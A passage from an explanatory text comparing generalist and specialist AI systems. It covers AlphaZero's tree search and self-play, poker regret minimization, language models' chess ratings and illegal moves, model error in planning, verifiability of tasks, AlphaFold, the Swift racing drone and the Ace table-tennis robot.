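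No excess can be negative, so if the sum is zero, every task with a positive share has zero excess. The generalist then has the lowest loss any model can reach on each of these tasks, so no specialist can do better on them.

The conditions are demanding because the model must have enough capacity to distinguish every pair of situations that any of the tasks distinguishes. It must also use those distinctions perfectly and keep the same weights for all tasks. Dalla Riva makes clear that the theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a model.

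A generalist can be almost optimal on average and still be far behind a specialist on a rare task. If its average excess is only 0.01 bits, it could have an excess of a full bit on a task that makes up 1% of the mixture, provided it is perfect at everything else. The theorem is also about predicting text or recorded actions, so a model that perfectly imitates mediocre players will still play at a mediocre level.

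Marjanović and colleagues provide some evidence from real language models. They compared the general model Llama-3.1-8B with a physics model and a chemistry model that other developers had made by further training the same base model. The general model did better across the science questions, and its lead was largest in physics and chemistry, the specialists' own fields. Each specialist answered some questions correctly that the general model missed, but these were spread about evenly across the sciences. Comparisons with general models of a different design gave similar results.

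Two specialists built from one base model are too few to support a general rule. Both also had the same broad training as the model they were compared with, and their additional specialized training may have erased some of what they had learned. The result therefore shows that training on a field's material does not guarantee an advantage in that field. It is weak evidence about a specialist designed and trained from the start for one well-defined task, such as a chess engine.

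Specialists face a stronger challenge in robotics. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites a test on 42 robot tasks in which GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main general model, ranked above all 40 public robot policies in the comparison. It did so without having its parameters adjusted for those tasks, but it was still limited in precision and in controlling fast movements.

### Whether interference shrinks with size

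More parameters should reduce the interference caused by limited capacity, as they did for the model with 30 languages. If gradients pointed in random directions, they would also hardly affect each other in a large network, because two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of magnitude about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.03 for a thousand parameters and 0.00003 for a billion. But the gradients of real tasks are not random, because the tasks rely on many of the same features.

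Reed and colleagues compared versions of Gato with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training, each larger version got closer to the scores of the expert programs it imitated. This is encouraging for generalists, but it does not measure interference between tasks, because a specialist would probably improve with size too. If a generalist goes from 50% to 70% of the expert score while a specialist goes from 70% to 90%, the gap remains 20 points. Testing for interference would require training both at several sizes, but the researchers trained the Atari-only network at only one.

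So for a fixed set of tasks, interference probably shrinks as the model gets larger, but these experiments do not show how fast it shrinks or whether it disappears. In practice, the set of tasks rarely stays fixed, because developers tend to use larger models for more tasks.

Some tasks also limit how big the model can be. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could control a robot arm in real time, and they expected a larger version to do better at Atari. The 2026 household robot partly avoids this limit by predicting 50 movements at once and carrying out up to 32 of them, about a second's worth, before it looks again. That leaves time to run a larger network, but the robot reacts more slowly if an object slips in the meantime.

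## How exact rules turn computing power into skill

A household robot that practises in a simulation learns from an imperfect copy of a kitchen, and some of what it learns is false in a real one. A chess program doesn't have this problem because it can practise in an exact simulator. The rules of chess fit into a short piece of code, and a game played inside that code is a real game of chess.

A system can practice in an exact simulator, playing as many games as the available computers allow. It can also use the simulator during a game to try out moves and replies before choosing one, a method researchers call search. Both uses turn computing power into skill without a human teacher.

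No computer can examine every possible position in chess or shogi. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, puts the number at 10<sup>47</sup> for chess and 10<sup>71</sup> for shogi. A computer examining 60 million positions a second would need about 5 × 10<sup>31</sup> years to get through the chess positions. A program therefore has to pick out the few moves worth examining and judge positions without playing them out to the end, and AlphaZero learns to do both.

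### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero's network takes a position $s$ and produces two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ gives a probability for every move, and $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The network's parameters, $\theta$, start out random, so both outputs are useless before training.

A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then improves on these outputs. It builds a tree of positions, starting from the one on the board, by making many passes through it, known as simulations. For each move $a$ from a position $s$, the program stores the network's probability $P(s,a)$, the number of visits so far $N(s,a)$, and the average value $Q(s,a)$ of the positions that those visits reached. At every position, a simulation follows the move with the highest

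$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where $c$ is a constant that sets how much the program explores. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, used this formula in AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, which played only Go. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The other one favours moves that the network considers likely and that the search has rarely tried.

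Suppose a position has three moves, the search has made 100 visits, and $c$ = 1:

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.3 | 35 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| C | 0.1 | 5 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.22 |

The next simulation follows B and continues down the tree by the same rule until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The program adds this position, and the network evaluates it once. If the value is −0.57 for the player who chose B, the average for B drops to (35 × 0.15 − 0.57)/36 = 0.13 and its total to 0.21. The simulation after that follows C, even though C has the lowest average and the network gave it a probability of only 10%.

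After the last simulation, the program converts each move's visit count into a probability. If 800 simulations visited moves A, B and C 200, 560 and 40 times, their probabilities are 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. The network's first guess was 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the search has changed the preferred move from A to B.

The search can correct the network because it has access to the rules. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the search uses the true result instead of the network's estimate, so near the end of a game it can find good moves even with a poor network. Training on those moves and results makes the network reliable in late positions. This makes searches from slightly earlier positions reliable, and so on back towards the opening.

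### How self-play trains the network

In training, AlphaZero plays both sides of every game and runs a search for each move. At the end, the rules give the result $z$, which is −1, 0 or 1. Every position in the game becomes a training example with two targets, the search's probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and the final result. Training reduces the loss

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \ln p_a + k\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

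whose last term discourages very large parameters. In the example above, suppose the network had predicted a value of 0.1 and the player went on to win. The value part of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The move part is 1.09, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched those of the search exactly. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, and these produce better targets still.

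Self-play also supplies an opponent of the right strength at every stage. A beginner who plays only against a world champion loses every game and learns little about which moves were better. But both sides can settle into the same habits and never see other kinds of positions, a gap that opponents of Go programs later exploited. AlphaZero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the start of each search so that the search tries some unlikely moves.

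Training on recorded human games produces weaker players than self-play does. Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted those moves better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network was beating it within 24 hours of training. Unlike self-play, which rewards a network for winning, imitation rewards it for matching the expert's move even when that move is a mistake.

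Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, report 44 million training games of chess in nine hours, with 800 simulations for each move. That is about 1,360 games a second. A person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play 44 million. Training took only nine hours because 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips made for neural networks, generated games at once, and one such chip would have needed about five years.

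*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) gives the final figures. Another 16 TPUs of a newer type trained the networks, which took 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. In chess, AlphaZero surpassed the 2016 version of Stockfish after four hours of training. The finished system played that version 1,000 times, with three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won 91% of its games against Elmo, the strongest shogi program of 2017.

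AlphaZero scored 0.57 points per game against Stockfish in chess, a lead of about 50 Elo points. It searched far less, examining 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million. It still won the match when given only a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. The two programs ran on different kinds of chips, so counting positions doesn't show which of them used more computing power.

Stockfish's method, alpha-beta search, assumes that each side will pick its best move and skips moves that cannot change the outcome. The method is sensitive to errors in the evaluations. If ten moves are all worth 0 and a network's estimates are off by up to 0.2 in either direction, the highest estimate would be close to 0.2, while the average would be close to 0. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why averaging suits a network, whose evaluations are generally good but sometimes badly wrong.

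AlphaZero's lead did not last. Stockfish still uses alpha-beta search but now has a neural network to help it judge positions, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) describes. It has since overtaken Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's method.

### What each property of the rules contributes

Chess and Go share several properties that make all this easier, and they are not equally important.

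In chess, a move leads to exactly one position, so a simulation needs to try it only once to see where it leads. Chance increases the number of possible positions. In backgammon, two dice can produce 21 different rolls, so looking two rolls ahead multiplies the number of positions by 441. Even so, Silver and colleagues list backgammon and Scrabble among the games in which self-play had already produced strong programs. A program can simulate dice rolls, so chance adds a manageable amount of computation if the simulator has the right probabilities.

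Errors in the simulator are harder to manage because they accumulate. If a model of the game predicts the result of each move correctly 99% of the time, it has only about a 60% chance of still having the right position after 50 moves.

Chess has a finite list of possible moves. AlphaZero's chess network has 4,672 outputs, one for each move its notation can express, and the program uses the rules to set the probability of illegal moves to zero. Only about 30 moves are legal in a typical position. The search's visit counts depend on this short list, because the search has to try the same move many times to find out how good it is. A steering wheel's angle can take infinitely many values, so a developer who wants to use the same kind of search has to round them to a short list.

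Exact rules give every game a clear result, so nobody has to judge 44 million games. Even Go's rules needed some care, because human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled the borders of their territory. AlphaGo Zero therefore trained with a version of the rules that a program can apply to any final board. The result alone gives very little information about a game of 80 moves, but the search makes up for this by producing a training target for every position.

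In a game of full information, both players see the whole board, so the position alone determines how well each side can do under best play. The search relies on this when it stops at a position and uses the network's estimate of that position's value instead of playing on.

### Hidden information and poker

In poker, players can't see each other's cards, so a position no longer has a value of its own. Rock-paper-scissors shows why. Suppose Anna secretly chooses first and Ben then chooses without seeing her choice. If both play as well as possible, they each pick every option a third of the time, and Anna's average result is 0 whichever option she picks. A search that looks one move ahead using these values rates rock, paper and scissors equally, so it could have Anna play rock every time. Ben could then beat her every time with paper.

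Rock was worth 0 only as long as Anna also played paper and scissors. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2018) explains that the values of positions under best play are enough to find the best moves in a game like chess, but not in a game like poker. *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown and Sandholm, 2017) notes that the best play in one part of a poker game can depend on parts the players never reach. A player who bets only with strong hands soon gets no calls, so how often to bluff with a weak hand depends on how that player would have bet with a strong one.

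Poker programs solved this with counterfactual regret minimization. The regret for an action is how much better the player would have done by choosing it. The program adds up the regrets for each action and chooses its next action with probability

$$\frac{R^+(a)}{\sum_b R^+(b)}$$

where $R^+(a)$ is the total regret for action $a$, or zero if that total is negative.

If Anna plays rock and Ben plays paper, she loses 1 point. Paper would have given her a draw and scissors a win, so her regrets are 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. She picks her next move in proportion to these regrets, playing paper with probability ⅓ and scissors with probability ⅔. Suppose she plays scissors and Ben plays rock. That adds 1 to the regret for rock and 2 to the regret for paper, so the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become ⅙, ½ and ⅓. When two programs play each other this way, their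 choices keep shifting, but the average over all rounds approaches one third for each option. That average strategy is an equilibrium, meaning neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

In poker, the program keeps a separate set of regrets for each situation a player can tell apart, and it uses the same strategy in that situation whatever the hidden cards are. The regrets are called "counterfactual" because each is weighted by how likely the deal and the other players' actions would be to lead to the situation if the player were trying to reach it.

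Libratus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, beat top professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. For the first half of each hand, it looked up its actions in a precomputed strategy. Later in the hand, it solved the entire remainder of the game again in finer detail. This also helped it respond to unexpected bets, since no-limit players may bet almost any amount and the precomputed strategy included only some amounts. Earlier programs treated an unexpected bet as a nearby size on their list, whereas the methods of Brown and Sandholm compute a new response to the actual bet.

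In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) moved on to six-player poker with Pluribus. Pluribus can search only a few actions ahead, instead of solving each hand to the end, because it lets the players choose among several ways of continuing from the point where the search stops. In the earlier example, Ben could then respond to a player who always picks rock, and the search would show that this strategy is bad.

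Pluribus saved a great deal of computing power by looking only a few actions ahead. Carnegie Mellon University reports that its preparation took 12,400 core hours, compared with about 15 million for Libratus. A core hour is one hour of work by one processor core. *Let's Read*, a commentary that quotes the Pluribus paper, says the preparation cost about $144 at the cloud prices of the time. Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center's *Life Isn't Chess* reports that Pluribus played 13 poker champions in June 2019, each of whom had won more than a million dollars.

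The proof that average strategies approach an equilibrium covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It doesn't extend to six players, so the evidence for Pluribus's skill comes from its results in actual play.

Hidden information therefore requires a different algorithm, but a poker program can still practice without limit by dealing itself hands. The rules are exact, and the chips measure success.

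### The present gap in chess

Language models learn chess from text rather than from millions of practice games, and they still play much worse than engines. On 15 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first among language models on ChessBenchLLM, a public leaderboard, with a rating of 2243. That rating is based on only 13 games and has a 95% confidence interval of 2038 to 2449. GPT-6 Astra was rated 1996 after 61 games, with an interval of 1895 to 2096. The site converts these ratings to roughly 2130 and 1760 on the scale used by FIDE, the international chess federation.

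The leader's rating is probably somewhat too high. The board lists well over a hundred models and settings, many with few games, and whichever comes first has usually had some luck. The same model is rated lower at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one, but the high-setting rating is based on a single game, which it lost. The site's operator also expects the models to do worse against people, who can find a weakness and keep exploiting it.

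ChessBenchLLM ties its ratings to the Lichess scale through a few programs with known Lichess ratings. The best engines' ratings, above 3,600, come from a different pool, so they aren't directly comparable with ChessBenchLLM's. A language model's rating also varies between tests. In August 2025, Google's Game Arena gave OpenAI's o3 an estimated human rating of 1686, according to Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published*, while ChessBenchLLM gives it 1334. Chessdom adds that a program needs an estimated rating of about 3,000 to enter the main engine championship.

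*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) compares an engine and a language model more fairly by rating both on the same scale, based on games against other programs on Lichess. Stockfish 16 reached a rating of 2940 with 1.5 seconds per position, and GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023, reached 1755. With a gap of 1,185 points, the language model should score about one point in 900 games against Stockfish.

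Language models have improved since then. On ChessBenchLLM, the leading model is rated 600 points above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Adding that to GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's rating of 1755 on the scale that Ruoss and colleagues used gives 2355, and an expected score of about 0.03 per game against Stockfish 16. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra gives 2108 and an expected score below 0.01. These ratings could easily be off by hundreds of points, since they combine two pools of players and some very small samples. They still suggest that engines remain far ahead, though the gap has roughly halved since 2023.

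### Illegal moves and lost positions

Some of the weakness might come from losing track of the pieces. *ChessBench* (July 2026), a short study of a separate leaderboard with a similar name, argues that this is the main cause. It reports that giving Claude Opus a list of the legal moves raised its share of legal moves from 8% to 73%. It also calculates that GPT-5.4, the steadiest model, lost at most 8.5% of its games through an illegal move. By the same formula, the limit for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the top-rated model, is 19%.

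The study is weak evidence because it takes its figures second-hand from a website and a language model apparently wrote it (the byline is "Claude.ai"). It also concedes that a list of legal moves might help because legality is hard to work out, even for a model that tracks the pieces correctly.

On ChessBenchLLM, illegal moves explain much less. The test gives the model the current board at every turn, and GPT-6 Astra's first attempt was legal 99.5% of the time. At that rate, the chance of at least one illegal attempt in a 40-move game is still about 18%, but ChessBenchLLM allows one retry before a model forfeits. Gemini 3.1 Pro is rated 2178 on this test, compared with 1149 in the July study. A model can also play legally but badly. GPT-5 made no illegal moves in 22 games and was rated 1085, while a program that plays random legal moves is rated 400.

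A model can also fail because of how it formats its answers, and such a failure is weak evidence about its skill at chess. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found that 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. About 65% of those failures occurred because the model gave too many replies that the test program could not read as an action, such as long passages of text in the wrong format.

A more convincing explanation is that language models lose track of the position when they calculate moves ahead. *Hallucinations on the Board* (2026) examined chess commentary by several models and found that the strongest ones rarely misplaced a piece on the current board. But GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 produced plausible-sounding lines of play that became inconsistent after several moves. Tools that checked whether moves were legal and looked up the board removed most simple errors, but the models still misjudged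 whether an attack worked or overlooked a defence.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a different game, where about 10% of the models' moves were invalid and the share grew as the game went on. A language model that reasons at length about a chess position is doing a kind of search, but it has to predict each new board, whereas an engine computes it.

### Search, practice and narrowness

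An engine has an exact simulator to search with, has trained on far more positions, and only plays chess. Experiments by Ruoss and colleagues help separate these advantages. They trained networks of up to 270 million parameters to judge chess moves without looking ahead. The positions came from 10 million human games on Lichess. Stockfish spent a twentieth of a second estimating the chance of winning for every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion evaluations.

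During a game, the network estimates the value of each legal move and plays the one with the highest estimate. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. The reason for the difference is unclear. Possible explanations are that people often resign in lost positions while programs play on, that people and programs rarely play each other on Lichess, and that programs may be better at punishing the network's occasional tactical mistakes.

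The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the starting positions had appeared in its training data, so memory doesn't explain its skill. AlphaZero with search solved 95.6%. In won positions, however, the network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing the game. To prevent this, when the network gave each of its top five moves a more than 99% chance of winning, the program used Stockfish to check this and choose among them.

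| System | Search during play | Rating against Lichess programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct | no | 1755 |
| Network with 9 million parameters | no | 2054 |
| Network with 270 million parameters | no | 2299 |
| Leela, value network alone | no | 2318 |
| Leela, 400 simulations per move | yes | 2620 |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 seconds per position | yes | 2940 |

Search adds about 300 points to Leela's network in these games. In a separate tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between the programs, it added 440 points to Leela and 478 to AlphaZero. Search added much more in Go, where AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played its most likely move without search and 5,185 with five seconds of search. The rating scales differ, and frequent draws compress ratings in chess, but in both games the same trained network plays far better when it can search with a simulator.

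These figures cover only search during play. Stockfish used search to produce every evaluation that the 270-million-parameter network learned from, and Leela's network trained on the results of its own searches. Both networks' skill without search therefore comes partly from earlier search, stored in their parameters. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained this way approached Stockfish's strength, but Stockfish was still 414 points stronger when given the same time limit it had for producing the training data.

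Practice also seems to contribute a lot. Even without search, Leela's value network is 563 points above GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a larger gap than search then adds. The quality of the feedback seems to matter as much as the number of games. Ruoss and colleagues trained a small network to copy only Stockfish's best move in each position, and it solved 65.7% of a set of puzzles. A network that learned the value of every legal move solved 83.3%. Most of that difference came from having about 30 times as many examples from the same positions. Language models usually learn chess from records of human games, which show only the move played in each position.

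The effect of narrowness itself is harder to isolate. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct is unlikely to be weak at chess because it has too few parameters, since a network with 9 million parameters was rated about 300 points higher. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct's size, but it is certainly many times larger. Interference from other tasks could still hurt its chess, and so could the tiny share of its training spent on the game.

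Building assumptions about one game into a system has had mixed effects. AlphaGo Zero used the symmetry of the Go board to turn each training position into eight. AlphaZero dropped this so that the same method would work for chess, and it still won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. In chess, *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), from the Leela project, describes a network adapted to the game. Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that this network plays better than their own networks of similar size and needs less computation.

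If the rough estimate of 2355 for the best current language model is right, it already plays about as well as the specialist networks do without search. Most of its remaining distance from Stockfish would then come from search, and a general model could close much of that distance by calling an engine or writing a simulator. If the estimate is 300 points too high, training on chess still accounts for a good part of the gap. To measure the effect of narrowness, researchers would need a general model trained on the same 15.3 billion evaluations as the specialist and able to use the same search. Any remaining difference in strength would be the effect of training on other things besides chess.

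## How agents learn tasks that have no exact rules

Nobody can write down the behaviour of a kitchen, or of the air around a racing drone, as exactly as the rules of chess. Even so, AlphaFold, a racing drone and a table-tennis robot have all matched or beaten experts without an exact simulator. Their developers found substitutes for the simulator, which work much better for some tasks than for others.

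### What can replace an exact simulator

The simplest substitute for exact rules is recorded data. A network can learn to steer a car from recordings of people driving, without simulating anything. However, the recordings cover only situations those drivers faced. Careful drivers rarely skid, so a network that copies them has almost no examples of how to handle a skid, and its small mistakes will put it in such situations more often than the drivers faced them.

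A developer can also train a network to predict the next situation from the current one and an action. An agent can then practise or search using this learned model, as AlphaZero does using the exact rules. DeepMind's MuZero searched with a learned model and still matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go. But MuZero could play millions of real games to train its model, and a robot can't attempt a physical task that many times.

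For machines that move, engineers usually start from the equations of physics and correct them with measurements:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action, $f$ is the physics and $r$ is a correction fitted to data. Suppose the equations predict that a ball will land 3.00 metres away and it lands at 3.04. The correction has to account for only the 4 centimetres, so it needs far less data than a model that learns the whole flight from scratch. The correction may still be wrong for shots unlike those the engineers measured.

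### How model errors limit planning

At 99% accuracy per step, a model gets a 100-step plan entirely right only about 37% of the time. But many mistakes hardly matter, so it is more useful to ask how far the model's predicted reward can be from the reward the agent gets.

The simulation lemma, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced in their work on reinforcement learning, puts a limit on this difference. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps and each step brings a reward between 0 and 1. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's largest error on any single step, meaning the greatest difference between the probability it gives to any set of outcomes and the true probability. If the model has the rewards right, then for any fixed way of acting, $\pi$, the predicted and real total rewards satisfy

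$$\left|V^{\pi}_{\text{model}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}\right| \le \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H-1)}{2}$$

The square comes from adding up errors that can grow with each step. If the model and the real task run side by side, they diverge at each step with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so after $t$ steps they have diverged with probability at most $t\varepsilon$. Before they diverge, they produce the same reward, and afterwards their rewards differ by at most 1 per step, so the expected difference in the next reward is at most $t\varepsilon$. Adding these bounds from $t$ = 0 to $H$ − 1 gives the formula.

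With $\varepsilon$ = 0.01, the limit is 0.45 points out of 10 for a ten-step task and 49.5 points out of 100 for a hundred-step task. The second task is ten times as long, but its limit is 110 times as large.

How close a real task comes to this limit depends on whether the agent can recover from mistakes. Suppose a model predicts 100 points over 100 steps because it never predicts a slip, but the real agent has a 1% chance of slipping at each step. On average, the agent gets 99 points if a slip loses only that step's point, and about 63 if the first slip ends the task.

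Planning tends to make the model's errors more harmful, because a planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward out of many. Among plans of similar real value, it will often pick one that the model overrates, just as a chess search can pick a bad move because of one overoptimistic evaluation. The chosen plan can fall short of the best available one by up to twice the lemma's limit, since the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one.

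### Measuring and planning again

An agent can avoid much of this error by replanning often. It plans ahead, carries out only the first action or two, measures where it is, and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control.

Suppose a drone's model gets the acceleration wrong by 0.1 metres per second squared, about 1% of gravity. After $t$ seconds, its predicted position is off by ½ × 0.1 × $t^2$ metres. That is 5 metres after ten seconds, 5 centimetres after one second, and half a millimetre after a tenth of a second. If the drone measures its position and speed ten times a second, each new prediction starts from the measured state, so the old error doesn't carry over.

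A network trained by reinforcement learning can get the same benefit without explicit planning, because it chooses each action from the latest sensor readings. Its training still depends on the model, but small errors matter less if it has learned to correct them as they appear.

Feedback can't undo a crash, however, and it comes too late if the sensors or motors are slow. It also doesn't fix a wrong judgement about the distant future. A driver who always knows exactly where the car is will still choose the wrong road every morning if the map shows too little traffic on it.

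### Automatic scoring is a separate condition

An agent that learns by practice needs an environment to practise in and a way to score its attempts. Some tasks provide only one of these. A painting program reproduces every digital brush stroke exactly, but it cannot score the picture. In share trading, profit gives an exact score, but nobody can accurately simulate the market.

Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), argues that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the ease of checking a solution. He lists five properties that make checking useful for training. His examples of how they apply include an invented diet of only bison and broccoli, and a geometry puzzle that asks for the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons of side 1.

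| Property of the check | Packing 11 hexagons | Bison and broccoli |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: everyone agrees on what is good | yes, a smaller outer hexagon is better | partly, since weight, lifespan and comfort may conflict |
| Fast: it takes seconds | yes, with only 55 pairs to test for overlap | no, it takes years |
| Scalable: many checks can run at once | yes, on more computers | only by recruiting more people |
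| Low noise: the result tracks real quality | yes, the geometry is exact | no, people differ and stray from the diet |
| Graded: it ranks good and bad attempts | yes, by the length of the side | yes, for example by blood pressure |

The hexagon puzzle has all five properties. At a thousand packings a second, a computer checks 86 million a day, and each result can guide the next attempt. The diet has a graded outcome, but a developer would wait years for one noisy result.

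Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed, and nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But as he points out, a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. That leaves few hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison, so this evidence supports his law less strongly than it seems to.

Easy checking isn't enough either. The lock with 20 binary digits gives an objective, instant and noiseless result, and an agent could try many copies of it at once. It lacks only a graded score, so the agent has to guess. Wei suggests creating a graded score by averaging pass-or-fail results over many attempts. This works if some attempts succeed, but if they all fail, the average is zero and the agent has no success to learn from. Wei's law also covers only tasks that are "possible to solve", so a failure on an easily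 checked task doesn't necessarily contradict it.

A score can also measure the wrong thing. Alperen Keles argues that two people would not write exactly the same tests for the same software. A program that passes every automatic test may still not do what its users want.

In *Rethinking verifiability*, Kim separates problems whose solutions a computer can check directly from those that need an answer key. The hexagon puzzle is the first kind. School mathematics problems are often the second kind, and so is predicting a protein's shape. A developer can score a network's practice attempts on proteins whose shapes are known, but only a laboratory experiment can show whether its prediction of an unknown shape is right.

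### AlphaFold: decades of experiments as an answer key

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. In principle, a computer could simulate the folding atom by atom. Each step of such a simulation covers about a femtosecond, a millionth of a billionth of a second, so a protein that folds in a millisecond needs about a trillion steps. Over that many steps, even small errors in the calculated forces could greatly affect the result.

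AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind entered in a public contest in 2020, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating how it folds. This avoids the errors that can build up over a long simulation.

AlphaFold trained mainly on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held about 170,000 protein structures found by experiment. DeepMind also used huge databases of protein sequences whose shapes nobody had measured. These sequences help because related species have slightly different versions of the same protein. If two amino acids touch in the folded shape, a change in one often goes with a compensating change in the other. For example, if position 12 has a positive charge in some species and a negative one in others, and position 80 usually has the opposite charge, the two positions are probably close together.

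The network keeps one table for the related sequences and another for every pair of positions, and repeatedly updates each from the other. If position A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network is designed to update its information about each pair using triangles of positions. A final part of the network turns the tables into coordinates, and the whole network then runs again with its own prediction as an extra input. DeepMind enlarged the training set by having an earlier version predict about 350,000 more structures and training on the parts it predicted with high confidence.

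In training, the score was mainly the error in the predicted positions of the atoms. The CASP contest uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It averages the percentages of amino acids within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, a little less than the width of a carbon atom. A prediction with 60%, 80%, 96% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score 84.

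CASP is also blind. The organisers send out the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have found or are about to find but have not yet published. Teams submit their predictions before seeing the shapes, so a program cannot simply have memorised them. AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 in 2020. According to DeepMind's 2021 paper in *Nature*, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, compared with 2.8 for the next best team.

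Most of Wei's properties hold here, but only because biologists had spent decades building an archive of known protein structures. Wei notes that work done in advance can make a task easier to check. AlphaFold also depends on the sequences of related proteins, and DeepMind found that its accuracy fell substantially when it had fewer than about 30 of them. The archive contains mostly stable structures, so it helps much less with proteins that keep changing shape.

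### Swift: a simulator corrected for one track

Unlike AlphaFold, a racing drone has to act, so it can't avoid the problem of accumulating errors. In drone racing, pilots steer small drones through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) built Swift, a drone that flies the course using only its own sensors and computer.

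The researchers trained Swift's control network in a physics simulator. They rewarded the network for progress towards the next gate and for keeping the gate in the camera's view, and penalized it for crashing. A computer can calculate these rewards and penalties at every step, so the network gets a graded score long before it finishes a lap. Training ran for 100 million simulated steps, which is nearly 12 days of flying at Swift's rate of 100 decisions a second, and took less than an hour on one desktop computer.

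A network trained only in the simulator would be unreliable on the real course. Simple equations don't fully capture how air flows around a fast drone, and vibration and blurred images make the drone's estimate of its position drift. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore flew the drone on the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position. They used the recordings to fit corrections for the drone's motion and perception, added these to the simulator and trained the network further.

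So little data was enough partly because the drone would fly the same track again. The corrections had to be accurate only for the speeds and turns that this track required. The University of Zurich's *Drone race* describes a purpose-built track in an aircraft hangar, where the races took place in June 2022. According to NEDO, a Japanese government technology agency, the track had seven gates in an area 25 metres square.

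Scimex's *Swift AI system can beat professional human drone pilots* reports that Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. It also flew the fastest race, half a second ahead of the best human time. The race time is stronger evidence of superhuman speed than the number of wins, because a racer only as good as its opponents would still win at least 15 of 25 races about 21% of the time. Swift lost mostly by crashing rather than by flying too slowly, so its lead over the pilots was larger in its best race than in a typical one.

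NEDO adds that the human pilots were more adaptable, and that Swift couldn't handle conditions that differed from its training, such as overly bright lighting. Guido de Croon, a drone researcher who commented on the work, says Swift would have to handle wind, less clearly marked gates and other drones, among other things, before it could beat people on any course. A human pilot can learn a new track in a few practice laps, while Swift needs a new round of training and probably new measurements.

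### Ace: better opponents expose errors in the model

Table tennis adds an opponent who can choose shots that the robot handles badly. Sony AI's robot Ace has an arm with six joints on a base that slides in two directions. *Hardware Design for Table Tennis Robot Capable of Beating Professional Players* (Mukai, Adodin and colleagues, 2026) explains how accurate the engineers' model of the arm had to be.

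The goal was for table tennis shots to land within 10 centimetres of the target. For a ball hit 2 metres behind the net and 30 centimetres above the table, that requires the racket's angle to be right to about 0.003 radians, or 0.17 degrees. A second goal was to get the racket's position right to within 0.4 centimetres, a tenth of the ball's diameter.

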